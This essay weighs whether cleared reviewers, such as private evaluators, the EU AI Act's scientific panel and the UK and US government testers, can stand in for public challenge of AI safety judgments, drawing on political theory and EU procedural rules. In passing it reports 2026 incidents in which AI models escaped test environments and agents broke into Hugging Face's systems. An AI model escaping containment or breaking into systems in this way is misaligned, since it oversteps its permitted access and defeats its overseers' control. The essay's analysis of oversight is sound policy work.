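# Cleared outside reviewers as substitutes for public challenge of AI safety judgments

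## Public challenge, secret evidence and the idea of a stand-in

Before a company releases a new AI model, it must decide whether the remaining danger is small enough to accept. Suppose the company worries that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It tests the model, finds that its safeguards stop nearly all dangerous requests, and announces that the model is safe enough. A sceptical outsider would want to see the test questions, the model's answers and, above all, the requests that got past the safeguards. The company cannot publish all of this, because a list of successful requests would show attackers how to get past the safeguards. So it lets a few outsiders examine the evidence in confidence and report their conclusions publicly.

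The company's announcement is a *safety judgment*, a decision by a company or public authority that the risk from an AI system or practice is acceptable. This judgment depends partly on facts about how likely and how bad the harm is. It also depends on whether that much risk is tolerable, and for whose benefit, which no experiment can settle. AI developers make most of these judgments themselves, by rules they wrote and can change. According to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a third-party review found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likens such self-assessment to companies "checking their own homework", which has a mixed record in other industries.

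Companies and governments withhold evidence for two different reasons. They withhold *hazard information* because publishing it could help someone cause harm, and *commercial secrets*, such as a method that makes a model cheaper to train, because competitors could profit from them. The public benefits when a company keeps a weapon recipe secret, but it has no such stake in the company's lead over its rivals. A single document can contain both kinds of information, so a company that wants to protect its lead has an obvious incentive to claim that publication would endanger the public. Companies sometimes openly give the commercial reason. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets.

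A *cleared reviewer* is an outsider who may see non-public evidence after being vetted and agreeing to keep it confidential. AI now has three kinds. Private evaluators are firms and non-profit groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test models by agreement with the developer. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding such work, amid many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have state backing but may still need the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Official expert panels, such as the scientific panel that advises the European Commission on general-purpose AI,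 consist of specialists whom a public authority appoints and binds to secrecy.

Brundage and colleagues concede that the simpler option, having companies publish more, would help, but they think it could never be enough, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Published results seldom show the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. Several of these authors work for organisations whose main work is evaluating AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain if people conclude that more evaluators are needed. That interest does not undermine the point about what published results leave out.

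### What public challenge is for

*Public contestation* is the ability of people outside a decision to see its reasons, object to them and get an answer. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to explain its importance, defined freedom in *Republicanism* (1997) as the absence of domination. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and would answer to nobody. Any power over other people raises the same worry, even when its holder means well, and Pettit's remedy is to make the holder answerable to the people subject to it.

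Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, argues that this does not rule out decisions by unelected experts. Elected politicians are poor judges of some questions because they have a stake in the answer. They cannot be relied on to ignore their interest in winning when they draw electoral boundaries, for example, so many countries give that task to an independent commission, much as they give control of interest rates to a central bank. Pettit considers such bodies compatible with democracy as long as people who think a decision fails to serve the common interest can challenge it "with some prospect of success". On his account, elections help good proposals reach the agenda, while contestation removes bad ones, including those that insiders push through by hiding what they are doing. An earlier conference draft, Pettit (2002), *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*,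 supports the same point by appealing to how people ordinarily use the word "democratic". Pettit doubts that many people would apply it to a country without such things as a viable opposition or an independent judiciary, however clean its elections.

Pettit compares citizens to newspaper editors. Editors control an article when they reject or amend it. They also control articles they leave unchanged, because writers censor themselves in anticipation, and an editor who could have intervened but chose not to shares responsibility for what appears. An editor who is not allowed to read the article loses all of these powers, and the public is in roughly that position when a company withholds the evidence behind a safety judgment.

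Pettit's later book *On the People's Terms* (2012) adds a test for the losing side. People who dislike a decision should be able to attribute it to tough luck, with no reason to see it as the will of someone who has power over them and need not care what they think. A decision to build a prison next to a town can pass this test if the procedure was fair and the town's objections were heard.

The argument so far concerns governments. Whether it also applies to AI companies depends on why anyone owes the public reasons for their decisions. One view is that lawmakers must justify laws because laws coerce people, but a company that sells a chatbot forces nobody to use it. Warren (2020), in *Participatory Deliberative Democracy in Complex Mass Societies*, defends a broader principle, that people should have some standing to influence any collective body whose decisions affect them, including markets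 and associations. This principle fits AI companies better, because someone who dies in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start may never have used the chatbot, and could not have escaped the risk by choosing another company's product.

Challenge has four benefits that matter for safety judgments. It finds errors. For example, a biologist outside the company may notice that the model was tested on textbook facts, when the hard part of making a weapon is the laboratory technique. It deters careless decisions, because people who expect questions prepare answers. It brings in neglected interests, such as those of hospital staff who point out that a risk that looks small on average would fall mostly on them. And it gives people, including those who lose, grounds to accept the result, since they have heard the reasons and had their objections answered.

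Secrecy damages some of these benefits more than others. A biologist who has signed a confidentiality agreement can spot a badly designed test as well as one who hasn't. But it is much less clear that the biologist would think of the hospital staff, or that the staff would have any reason to feel that someone had answered them.

### The argument for a stand-in

The argument for letting a cleared reviewer take the public's place draws on two separate bodies of political theory, one about secrecy and one about trust. Its steps are as follows.

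1. The people whom a safety judgment affects have a claim to challenge it.
2. Some of the evidence would do serious harm if the company published it, so they cannot challenge that part directly.
3. Such secrecy is tolerable if the public can openly debate the decision to keep the secret.
4. People may reasonably rely on another person's judgment when they have grounds to think that person competent and on their side.
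5. A cleared reviewer can see the secret evidence, and can be both competent and on the public's side.
6. Therefore a cleared reviewer's conclusions can stand in for public challenge, as far as the secret part of the evidence is concerned.

The claim about tolerable secrecy comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who asked in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) how a democracy can hold officials to account for policies that would fail if everyone knew about them. His answer was "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Citizens need not know the secret, but they should know that it exists and what kind of secret it is, and they should be able to argue about whether to keep it.

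Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting the rights of others is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who plan a raid on a local mafia. If they announce the date, the criminals will hide and the raid will fail, but this hardly shows that the raid is unjust. The police can still announce their general policy of making surprise raids, and the public can debate it. The encyclopedia applies the same reasoning to officials who refuse even to confirm that a document exists. Such refusals can be defensible, provided that the permitted grounds for refusal are open to public discussion and someone checks how officials use them.

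*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), which sets out to develop Thompson's claim, distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones. A secret is *shallow* when people know it exists but not what it contains, and *deep* when they don't know there is anything to ask about. The article defends only shallow secrets. This matters for AI because some *non-disclosure agreements*, contracts that forbid a reviewer to reveal specified information, also forbid the reviewer to mention the agreement itself. Such a clause turns a shallow secret into a deep one, and Thompson's condition then fails.

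The condition is harder for a company to meet than for a state. A legislature can debate the rules officials use to classify documents. AI developers, as Brundage and colleagues observe, typically give outsiders access to non-public information through tailor-made contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The public can't argue about where a company drew the line on secrecy if it doesn't know where that line is.

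The same 2018 article discusses parliamentary committees that inspect secret services behind closed doors, the closest existing parallel to cleared reviewers. Their advantage over releasing the files decades later is that they can act while action still helps. They also have two weaknesses, both of which carry over to AI. Nobody watches the committee, so its members may ignore problems, especially when they belong to the governing party. The committee also depends on the secret-holders for its information, so if they share only what supports their case, it will have little independent information. The proposed remedies include giving the opposition seats on the committee and having a second body to which the committee can refer its findings. A chapter of *Secret Government* likewise defends closed-door deliberation among legislators, but only if they are accountable to somebody outside and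 the participants are chosen by a special method.

The steps about reliance come from work on trust. In a 2012 chapter, the political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed that citizens use *minipublics* as trusted proxies. A minipublic is a group of ordinary people, chosen more or less at random, who study an issue, discuss it and make a recommendation. Most citizens cannot study most issues, but they can decide whose conclusions to rely on. Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, explain that to do this soundly, the truster must judge that the other person is competent in the matter at hand and has interests aligned with the truster's own. Someone who has grounds for both judgments can stop monitoring that person and spend the effort where trust is weaker.

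On Warren and Gastil's account, a patient can trust a doctor without knowing medicine, as long as the patient knows that institutions train and certify doctors and discredit the incompetent and the corrupt. AI evaluation has hardly any such institutions yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating them, with an accreditation scheme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" to police it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A reviewer can apply settled methods in private and report the result, but until such methods exist, the choice of method is a large part of what outsiders would want to contest.

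Cleared reviewers also differ from the members of a minipublic, who earn some trust by being ordinary people with no special stake, drawn from the public they advise. A cleared reviewer is a specialist, often one whom the developer picked. Ballange (2024) argues that citizens should trust even a minipublic's recommendations only if its deliberations were open to the public throughout and its members can justify the outcome to those who did not take part. A reviewer of hazard information cannot meet the first condition at all and can meet the second only in part.

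### Blind deference and ordinary deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont rejects this kind of proxy altogether. Her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* argues that institutions bypass self-government when they ask citizens to accept a decision they cannot judge, even when the decision is good. Lafont calls such acceptance *blind deference*. As she defines it in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020), a person defers blindly when she has no reason to expect the other party to decide as she would have after thinking the matter through with the relevant information.

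For Lafont, deference is blind when a citizen does not know whether those she defers to share her values. Lafont accepts that someone who knows nothing about a technical question can rely on an adviser who shares her aims. But choosing an adviser carefully does not prevent blindness, because a citizen may have excellent grounds for thinking a panel wise and still not know whether it shares her values. This is Lafont's objection to MacKenzie and Warren. Minipublics seldom agree unanimously, and an outsider who simply adopts the majority's view has no more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does. She can obey the recommendation but cannot make it her own, because it might rest on any of several incompatible reasons and she does not know which.

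Warren replies that people constantly defer to airline pilots, physicians, judges and government agencies, and that mass democracy would be impossible if they didn't. In Warren's view, this deference is not blind, because people have already judged that the other party's interests match their own, and they can resume monitoring, remove the person or leave if the trust proves misplaced. The distinction to draw, on this view, is between warranted and unwarranted deference.

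The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Lafont calls her distinction similar to Warren's, and both would ask of any reviewer what reason outsiders have to expect agreement. Applied to AI, though, her objection implies that a proxy can stand in for the public only on the factual part of a safety judgment. If a reviewer reports that a model gives a novice little help with a weapon, deference is reasonable because nearly everyone wants the true answer and so their interests align. The reviewer may add that the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits, but people weigh the benefits of AI very differently, and expertise in testing models confers no special authority to weigh them. If the public deferred to the reviewer on whether the risk is acceptable, it would be deferring blindly in exactly Lafont's sense.

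Warren's examples also slightly favor the reviewer. The passenger chose to fly, and the pilot shares the risk. People exposed to the risk from an AI model often cannot opt out, and in that case their silence does not show trust. MacKenzie and Moore (2024), in *As if trust*, describe a man whose roof leaks in a rainy part of England. He has little reason to trust the available roofers, but the roof needs fixing, so he pays thousands of pounds in advance, as if he trusted them. Governments and customers who go along with a reviewer's verdict because they have no other source of information may be doing the same, so a company should not take their compliance as evidence of trust.

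### What a favourable report is worth

How much reason outsiders have to trust a reviewer's judgment depends heavily on *capture*, the bending of that judgment towards the interests of the body under review. The most obvious cause is money, when the developer pays the fee and could give the next contract to someone else. Reviewers may also worry about losing access if they embarrass the developer, or hope to work for it one day. Even without these incentives, years of friendly cooperation may make the developer's assumptions seem natural to a reviewer. None of this requires conscious dishonesty, which is one reason capture is hard for outsiders to detect, and often for reviewers themselves.

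A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the mere possibility of capture reduces the value of a reviewer's report. In this example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model carries a high risk. An honest reviewer examines the model and reports either "low risk" or "high risk". The reviewer reports "low risk" in 90% of cases where the risk is low and in 10% of cases where it is high.

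Among 1,000 such models, 200 would be high-risk and 800 low-risk. The honest reviewer would report "low risk" for 20 of the high-risk models and 720 of the low-risk ones. So 20 of the 740 "low risk" reports would be wrong, and a reader who hears "low risk" should lower the estimated chance that the model is high-risk from 20% to about 3%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer has captured the reviewer, and that a captured reviewer always reports "low risk". The 200 high-risk models now receive 74 favourable reports, 14 from honest mistakes and 60 from capture. The 800 low-risk models receive 744. After a favourable report, the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is high-risk falls only to 74 in 818, or about 9%, which is about three times the figure without capture.

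Greater skill helps little. Even if the reviewer never made an honest mistake, a 30% chance of capture would still leave the estimate at about 7% after a favourable report. Removing the remaining doubt requires evidence about the reviewer, such as the source of their income or the terms of their contract. A past report that embarrassed the same developer would be stronger evidence, because in this simple model a captured reviewer never writes one.

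A report of "high risk", by contrast, raises the reader's estimate to about 69% whatever the chance of capture, because a captured reviewer never makes such a report and anyone who does must be honest. These figures are only a rough guide, since real capture is a matter of degree and a half-captured reviewer might publish mild criticism to look independent. Even so, a developer gains from having a reviewer whom the public can check, because readers who cannot verify a reviewer's independence give even an honest developer's safe model much less credit than it deserves.

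### Six questions to ask about a reviewer

The theory and the arithmetic together suggest what an outsider needs to find out before letting a cleared reviewer stand in for public challenge.

1. Who chooses the reviewer? A developer that can pick among several reviewers can pick the most sympathetic, and need not corrupt anyone. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for this reason, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
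2. Who pays? The same authors call for compulsory disclosure of financial ties, for waiting periods when people move between a developer and its auditor, and for ways of paying that make the auditor less dependent on the company.
3. What does the reviewer see? At the level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest of their four levels could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and that level is not yet feasible.
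4. What may the reviewer say? A contract may give the company a *redaction right*, which lets it remove information from the report before publication, or a *publication veto*, which lets it stop the report altogether. Even without either, a reviewer may publish a bare conclusion. The opposite norm, *evidence transparency*, asks reviewers to publish the evidence as well, so that others can judge the conclusion for themselves.
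5. Must anyone argue for those outside? A reviewer who sets out to be neutral may still never put the question that a worried outsider would have put. In British courts that hear secret evidence, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates put such questions for the person who may not see it.
6. Who must answer the findings? Pettit's citizens can challenge a decision with some prospect of changing it. If a developer may read a critical report, thank the reviewer and release the model unaltered without giving a reason, the reviewer has supplied information, perhaps very good information, and nobody has contested anything.

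## The European Union's scientific panel and its confidentiality rules

Private evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. The European Union has created a panel of 60 experts that can obtain a company's evidence through the European Commission, the Union's executive, which can impose fines. The panel advises the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the AI Act of 2024's rules for *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the whole Union.

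### The powers in the Act

Article 68 of the Act creates the panel. Its members must keep whatever they learn confidential and may not take instructions from anyone, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a formal warning with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

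The next two articles provide ways to check such a suspicion. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer, including at the panel's request. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself, in particular after an alert, and the Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to run the tests. Developers must comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A further regulation on how to run evaluations took effect eight days later. Its draft, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, let the Commission ask for a model's source code and its *weights*,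 the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy.

This access comes with confidentiality duties under Article 78, which requires everyone who applies the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets, source code, public security and the conduct of investigations. Authorities must also request only data they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion helps protect against theft, but it may also prevent anyone from checking years later whether the reviewers read the evidence correctly. The article includes an exception, taken from the EU's trade-secrets law, for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It is doubtful that this would protect panel members, since they also sign a separate declaration of confidentiality with no such exception.

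### An imagined alert

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Suppose a biologist on the panel reads a paper suggesting that a new model will guide a novice through the laboratory steps of growing a dangerous virus, although the developer has announced that its safeguards prevent this.

A biologist on the panel may start preparing an alert without permission. The work is unpaid, because the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested. If three members want a hearing with outside witnesses, the chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise one. The secretariat consists of the AI Office and the Commission's research centre.

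To go beyond the published paper, the biologist needs the developer's test records, which the panel cannot request from the developer directly. The Commission or the secretariat must first appoint the biologist as *rapporteur*, the member in charge of a task. The rapporteur must then apply to the AI Office with the backing of a third of the panel, which is 20 of the 60 members. The application must show that the task is impossible without the records and that it asks for no more than necessary. The AI Office weighs this against the developer's trade secrets and has two weeks to answer. It must give the panel its reasons for any refusal. If it agrees, the Commission demands the records, and the rapporteur and at most two other members, called contributors, may read them for a limited time.

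The panel can then send the alert if a majority of all its members, or 31, vote for it. The AI Office has two weeks to evaluate the alert, counted from when the office considers it complete, and can ask for more information at any point. After the evaluation, the office may demand further information, test the model, ask for corrective measures or close the alert. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit. If it goes ahead, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. The Commission may then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

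| Stage | Who sees the developer's non-public evidence | What the 2025 regulation makes public |
|---|---|---|
| The biologist has a concern | Nobody on the panel | Nothing, unless the panel holds a hearing |
| The panel asks for records | The AI Office, then up to three members | Nothing; the AI Office reports such requests to the Board |
| The panel votes | The same three members | Nothing |
| The AI Office closes the alert | The AI Office and those members | Nothing |
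| The AI Office investigates | The AI Office, its advisers from the panel and any appointed evaluators | Nothing |
| The Commission restricts the model | The same people | Nothing, though customers would notice |

At least 28 of the 31 members needed for a majority would be voting on records they had not read, so a vote that appears to reflect 31 separate readings of the evidence may reflect only three. The members who had not read the records would have to rely on the three who had, much as the public relies on the panel. The vote still has some value, because experts can question a colleague's reasoning far better than most citizens could.

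The regulation requires the AI Office to tell the panel why it refused a request for records, but not why it closed an alert, which is the more serious decision. A biologist on the panel who thought the office had made a mistake would risk dismissal by the Commission for breaking confidentiality if they gave the records to a newspaper.

### How the Commission chose the members

The European Commission opened applications for its AI scientific panel on 16 June 2025, with a deadline of 14 September (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and had to be independent of any AI provider. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve in a personal capacity for 24 months, and the Commission can renew their terms.

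The Commission had to consider nationality as well as expertise when choosing the panel's members. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, its partners in the European Economic Area. Each of these countries gets at least one member if it has a suitable candidate, and none may have more than three. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, criticised these rules in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, before the Commission had chosen anyone. He said member states had pressed the Commission into national quotas, and doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply a specialist in the most advanced models. He wanted younger researchers and people with experience of testing models from outside the companies.

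Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg each have a member, so the European Commission did not use the quotas' escape clause to leave out the small states. The Commission said that it had ensured "top-tier expertise" and had also considered geography and gender. This only partly answers Zenner, because it does not show whether a stronger candidate lost a seat to a quota. The list does include several of the independent testers he had asked for.

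Under the independence test, a member may not be employed by an AI provider during the term or have a contract with one that could affect the member's independence. Earlier employment is allowed, but candidates had to declare it on a form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). The form covers jobs, consultancy, research funding and public positions over the previous five years, current investments and patents, and the interests of spouses, children and parents. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate. Officials decide whether it is a conflict, and may then reject the person or exclude them from particular discussions and votes. The Commission publishes appointees' forms but takes technical steps to keep them out of search results.

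### Ties to industry

Several members have worked for companies that the panel may have to judge. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Jacob Hilton was a researcher there. Kamilė Lukošiūtė has worked at Anthropic and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. Other members come from private evaluators. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. The independence test covers a member's own contracts, but it is less clear how the test treats a contract between a developer and the member's employer.

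Some panel members have other kinds of ties. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for developers and now advise on enforcing it. A developer might well object that the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has directed The Future Society, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement. According to the University of Cambridge, three members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belong to one of its research centres, and two more used to. These five may share assumptions that they wouldn't think to declare on a form.

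None of these ties breaks the rules, and some are useful. A former employee knows what records a company keeps and which questions it would prefer to avoid. Zenner accepted that the best specialists often have links with industry, and thought this was not a problem if enough members had none and the panel as a whole was impartial. That standard is fair for a vote of the whole panel, but it works less well for the three members who read a developer's records, because the other 57 cannot correct a biased reading of documents they have never seen. The Commission largely controls the choice of those three, which probably matters more than the balance of the full list.

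### The Code of Practice

Developers make their own safety judgments long before the panel sees anything, and they may hire outsiders to help. The Commission's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

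Appendix 3.5 of the code commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must know the field, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. A signatory may skip the outside test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

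Under the first exception, the company itself judges whether a new model is as safe as an old one, which is a judgment one might want an outsider to check. The second exception has a sensible purpose, because there are few good evaluators and a small developer could otherwise wait indefinitely. But the company sets the terms it offers, and an evaluator may turn down a contract because the terms are bad.

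The company must describe its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk in a *model report*, which goes to the AI Office. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain why in the report. The code calls for a published summary only as far as one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. A reader of the summary therefore cannot tell whether the missing material is hazard information or commercial secrets. The AI Office can compare the two versions, but the panel has no automatic right to do so.

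The code gives better terms to researchers who test a model after its release. Signatories promise not to sue those who follow certain rules, and not to delay or block their findings for more than 30 business days, unless publication would do exceptional harm. This nearly abolishes the publication veto for this group, but it does not give them the unpublished evidence behind the original judgment.

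All this depends heavily on what companies choose to report. In an open letter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). One case supports their complaint. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

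### What an outsider can obtain

The Commission must publish the names, CVs and declarations of the panel's members, the panel's rules of procedure, and the participants and conclusions of its hearings. It must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, "except where this would entail the disclosure" of business secrets or "strategic interests of the Union".

The last exception is worded broadly enough for the Commission to try to withhold a conclusion because its timing is awkward, even if publishing it wouldn't help terrorists or competitors. During a trade dispute with Washington, for instance, the panel might conclude that an American model is dangerous. The regulation also doesn't require the Commission to announce that it has withheld an opinion.

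Alerts are not on the list. The European Commission's call for applicants lists "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts" separately, which suggests that an alert is not an opinion, although someone could argue that it is one because warning the AI Office is among the panel's tasks. In the terms of the 2018 article on state secrecy, a particular alert could be a deep secret, but the existence of the alert procedure is a shallow one at most, because anyone can read the rules.

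Regulation 1049/2001 still lets any EU citizen or resident request a document that the Commission holds and, after a final refusal, go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court. Article 4 lists the grounds for refusal, which happen to follow the distinction between the two kinds of secret. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, however strong the case for openness. If disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, the Commission must refuse unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission would almost certainly withhold a list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards, but it might release the date of an alert and the name of the model.

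The law gives outsiders a real chance of obtaining old documents, but very little chance of challenging a safety judgment while it still matters. A requester must argue that the public interest in disclosure outweighs a harm she cannot examine, when she has not read the document and may not know it exists. Judges have overturned refusals by the EU's food safety authority to release studies of a weedkiller, but they relied partly on a special rule about emissions into the environment. A court case can also last longer than the model stays on the market.

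### What the panel has done so far

The panel started work in the summer when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Google reported similar incidents. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal demands for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The demands covered security, independent external testing and the monitoring of models after release. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, did not tell journalists which companies had received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

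On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about the incidents. It then contributed questions to further demands the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* outlines these questions, which required the companies to list every case in which a model broke out of containment, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. At its first in-person meeting, on 23 November, the panel discussed which subjects to take up, including evaluations, cyber risk, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

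The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no qualified alert, and none is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that the panel has sent none, because the Commission does not have to announce one. The panel has helped put questions to companies that might have ignored them if a newspaper had asked. Outsiders have not yet seen the answers or any panel finding based on them.

The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has no power to demand a company's records, has been more public than the EU panel. On 21 September it published its own assessment of the Hugging Face break-in, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which concluded that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents. Because the assessment is public, anyone can dispute its reasoning. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel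 and sits on the EU one, so the caution of individual scientists can hardly explain why one panel is more public than the other.

### Who checks the Commission?

The best argument for the EU's design is that the developer loses most of its usual means of influence over reviewers. It does not choose or pay them, and has no right to edit their opinions. It cannot simply refuse access, as Anthropic did when it kept its latest model from the British institute. The secrecy rules are public law, so they are open to debate in a way that a private contract is not. Each of these features makes the developer less likely to capture the reviewers, and so makes a favourable report more credible.

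This protection has gaps. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people, which is small compared with the companies it must inspect. Lawyers also disagree about models that are still in testing, which is when the summer's incidents happened. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, so it is uncertain how the enforcement powers apply to a model that has never been on sale.

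More staff and clearer drafting could fix those problems. The harder problem is the Commission's control over the panel. The Commission appoints the members, renews their terms, runs half of the panel's administration through the AI Office, decides which evidence the panel may see, receives its warnings and controls most of what it publishes. Once the AI Office closes an alert, the safety judgment is also partly the Commission's own. A Commission spokesperson has said that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards. A wrongly closed alert would therefore embarrass the Commission, which would also decide whether to make the alert public.

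The panel's members have some independence. Most have careers elsewhere, and many would damage their reputations by keeping quiet about a scandal. They are barred from taking instructions, and before they send an alert they can vote to ask as many questions as a public hearing would. But the public cannot see them use this independence, and only the developer has a formal right of reply. The people whom the virus might kill have none. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules for proceedings that may end in a fine let the developer respond in writing to preliminary findings and see the file.

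Much of this would improve if the Commission published the date of each alert, the model concerned, the outcome and a short reason for the outcome. The notice would not need to include trade secrets or instructions for causing harm. It might alert attackers to a weakness that the developer had not yet fixed, but that risk justifies delaying the notice by some weeks, not withholding it altogether.

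## Government testers in Britain and the United States

The EU's scientific panel can obtain a developer's records because the Commission can demand them, but government testers in Britain and the United States have no such backing. Companies still let them test new models, often before release. The testers' governments also hold secret intelligence about people who might misuse those models.

### Two offices without legal powers

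Britain's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament created it, so it has no legal right to see a model, and a minister can change its task without a vote. The institute said in 2024 that it was not a regulator and could not declare a system safe. The institute supplies evidence, but the company makes the safety judgment.

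The American office began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described it as "pro-innovation, pro-science". NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* page describes the office as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI, so the same office examines AI companies and manages relations with them. By October 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

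CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The think tank IFP estimates that a much larger CAISI would cost up to $84 million, roughly what Britain already spends.

### What the companies have agreed

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute their major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the announced total to five developers (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Later that month the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

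Britain has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all from 2025. These are statements of intent with no legal force, and they describe cooperation with the institute only in general terms.

The public descriptions of these agreements cover access in much more detail than secrecy. The 2024 American announcement covered testing, joint research and feedback to the companies, but not who could stop a publication or how a company could withdraw. In Britain, the best guide is the institute's 2024 statement of its approach. The institute planned to publish only some of its results, to withhold proprietary and national-security information, and to keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could prepare a model for the test.

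Access is voluntary in both countries, so a developer that submits one model for testing can easily withhold the next. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but Ruberry reported that Anthropic later declined to submit another model to the institute.

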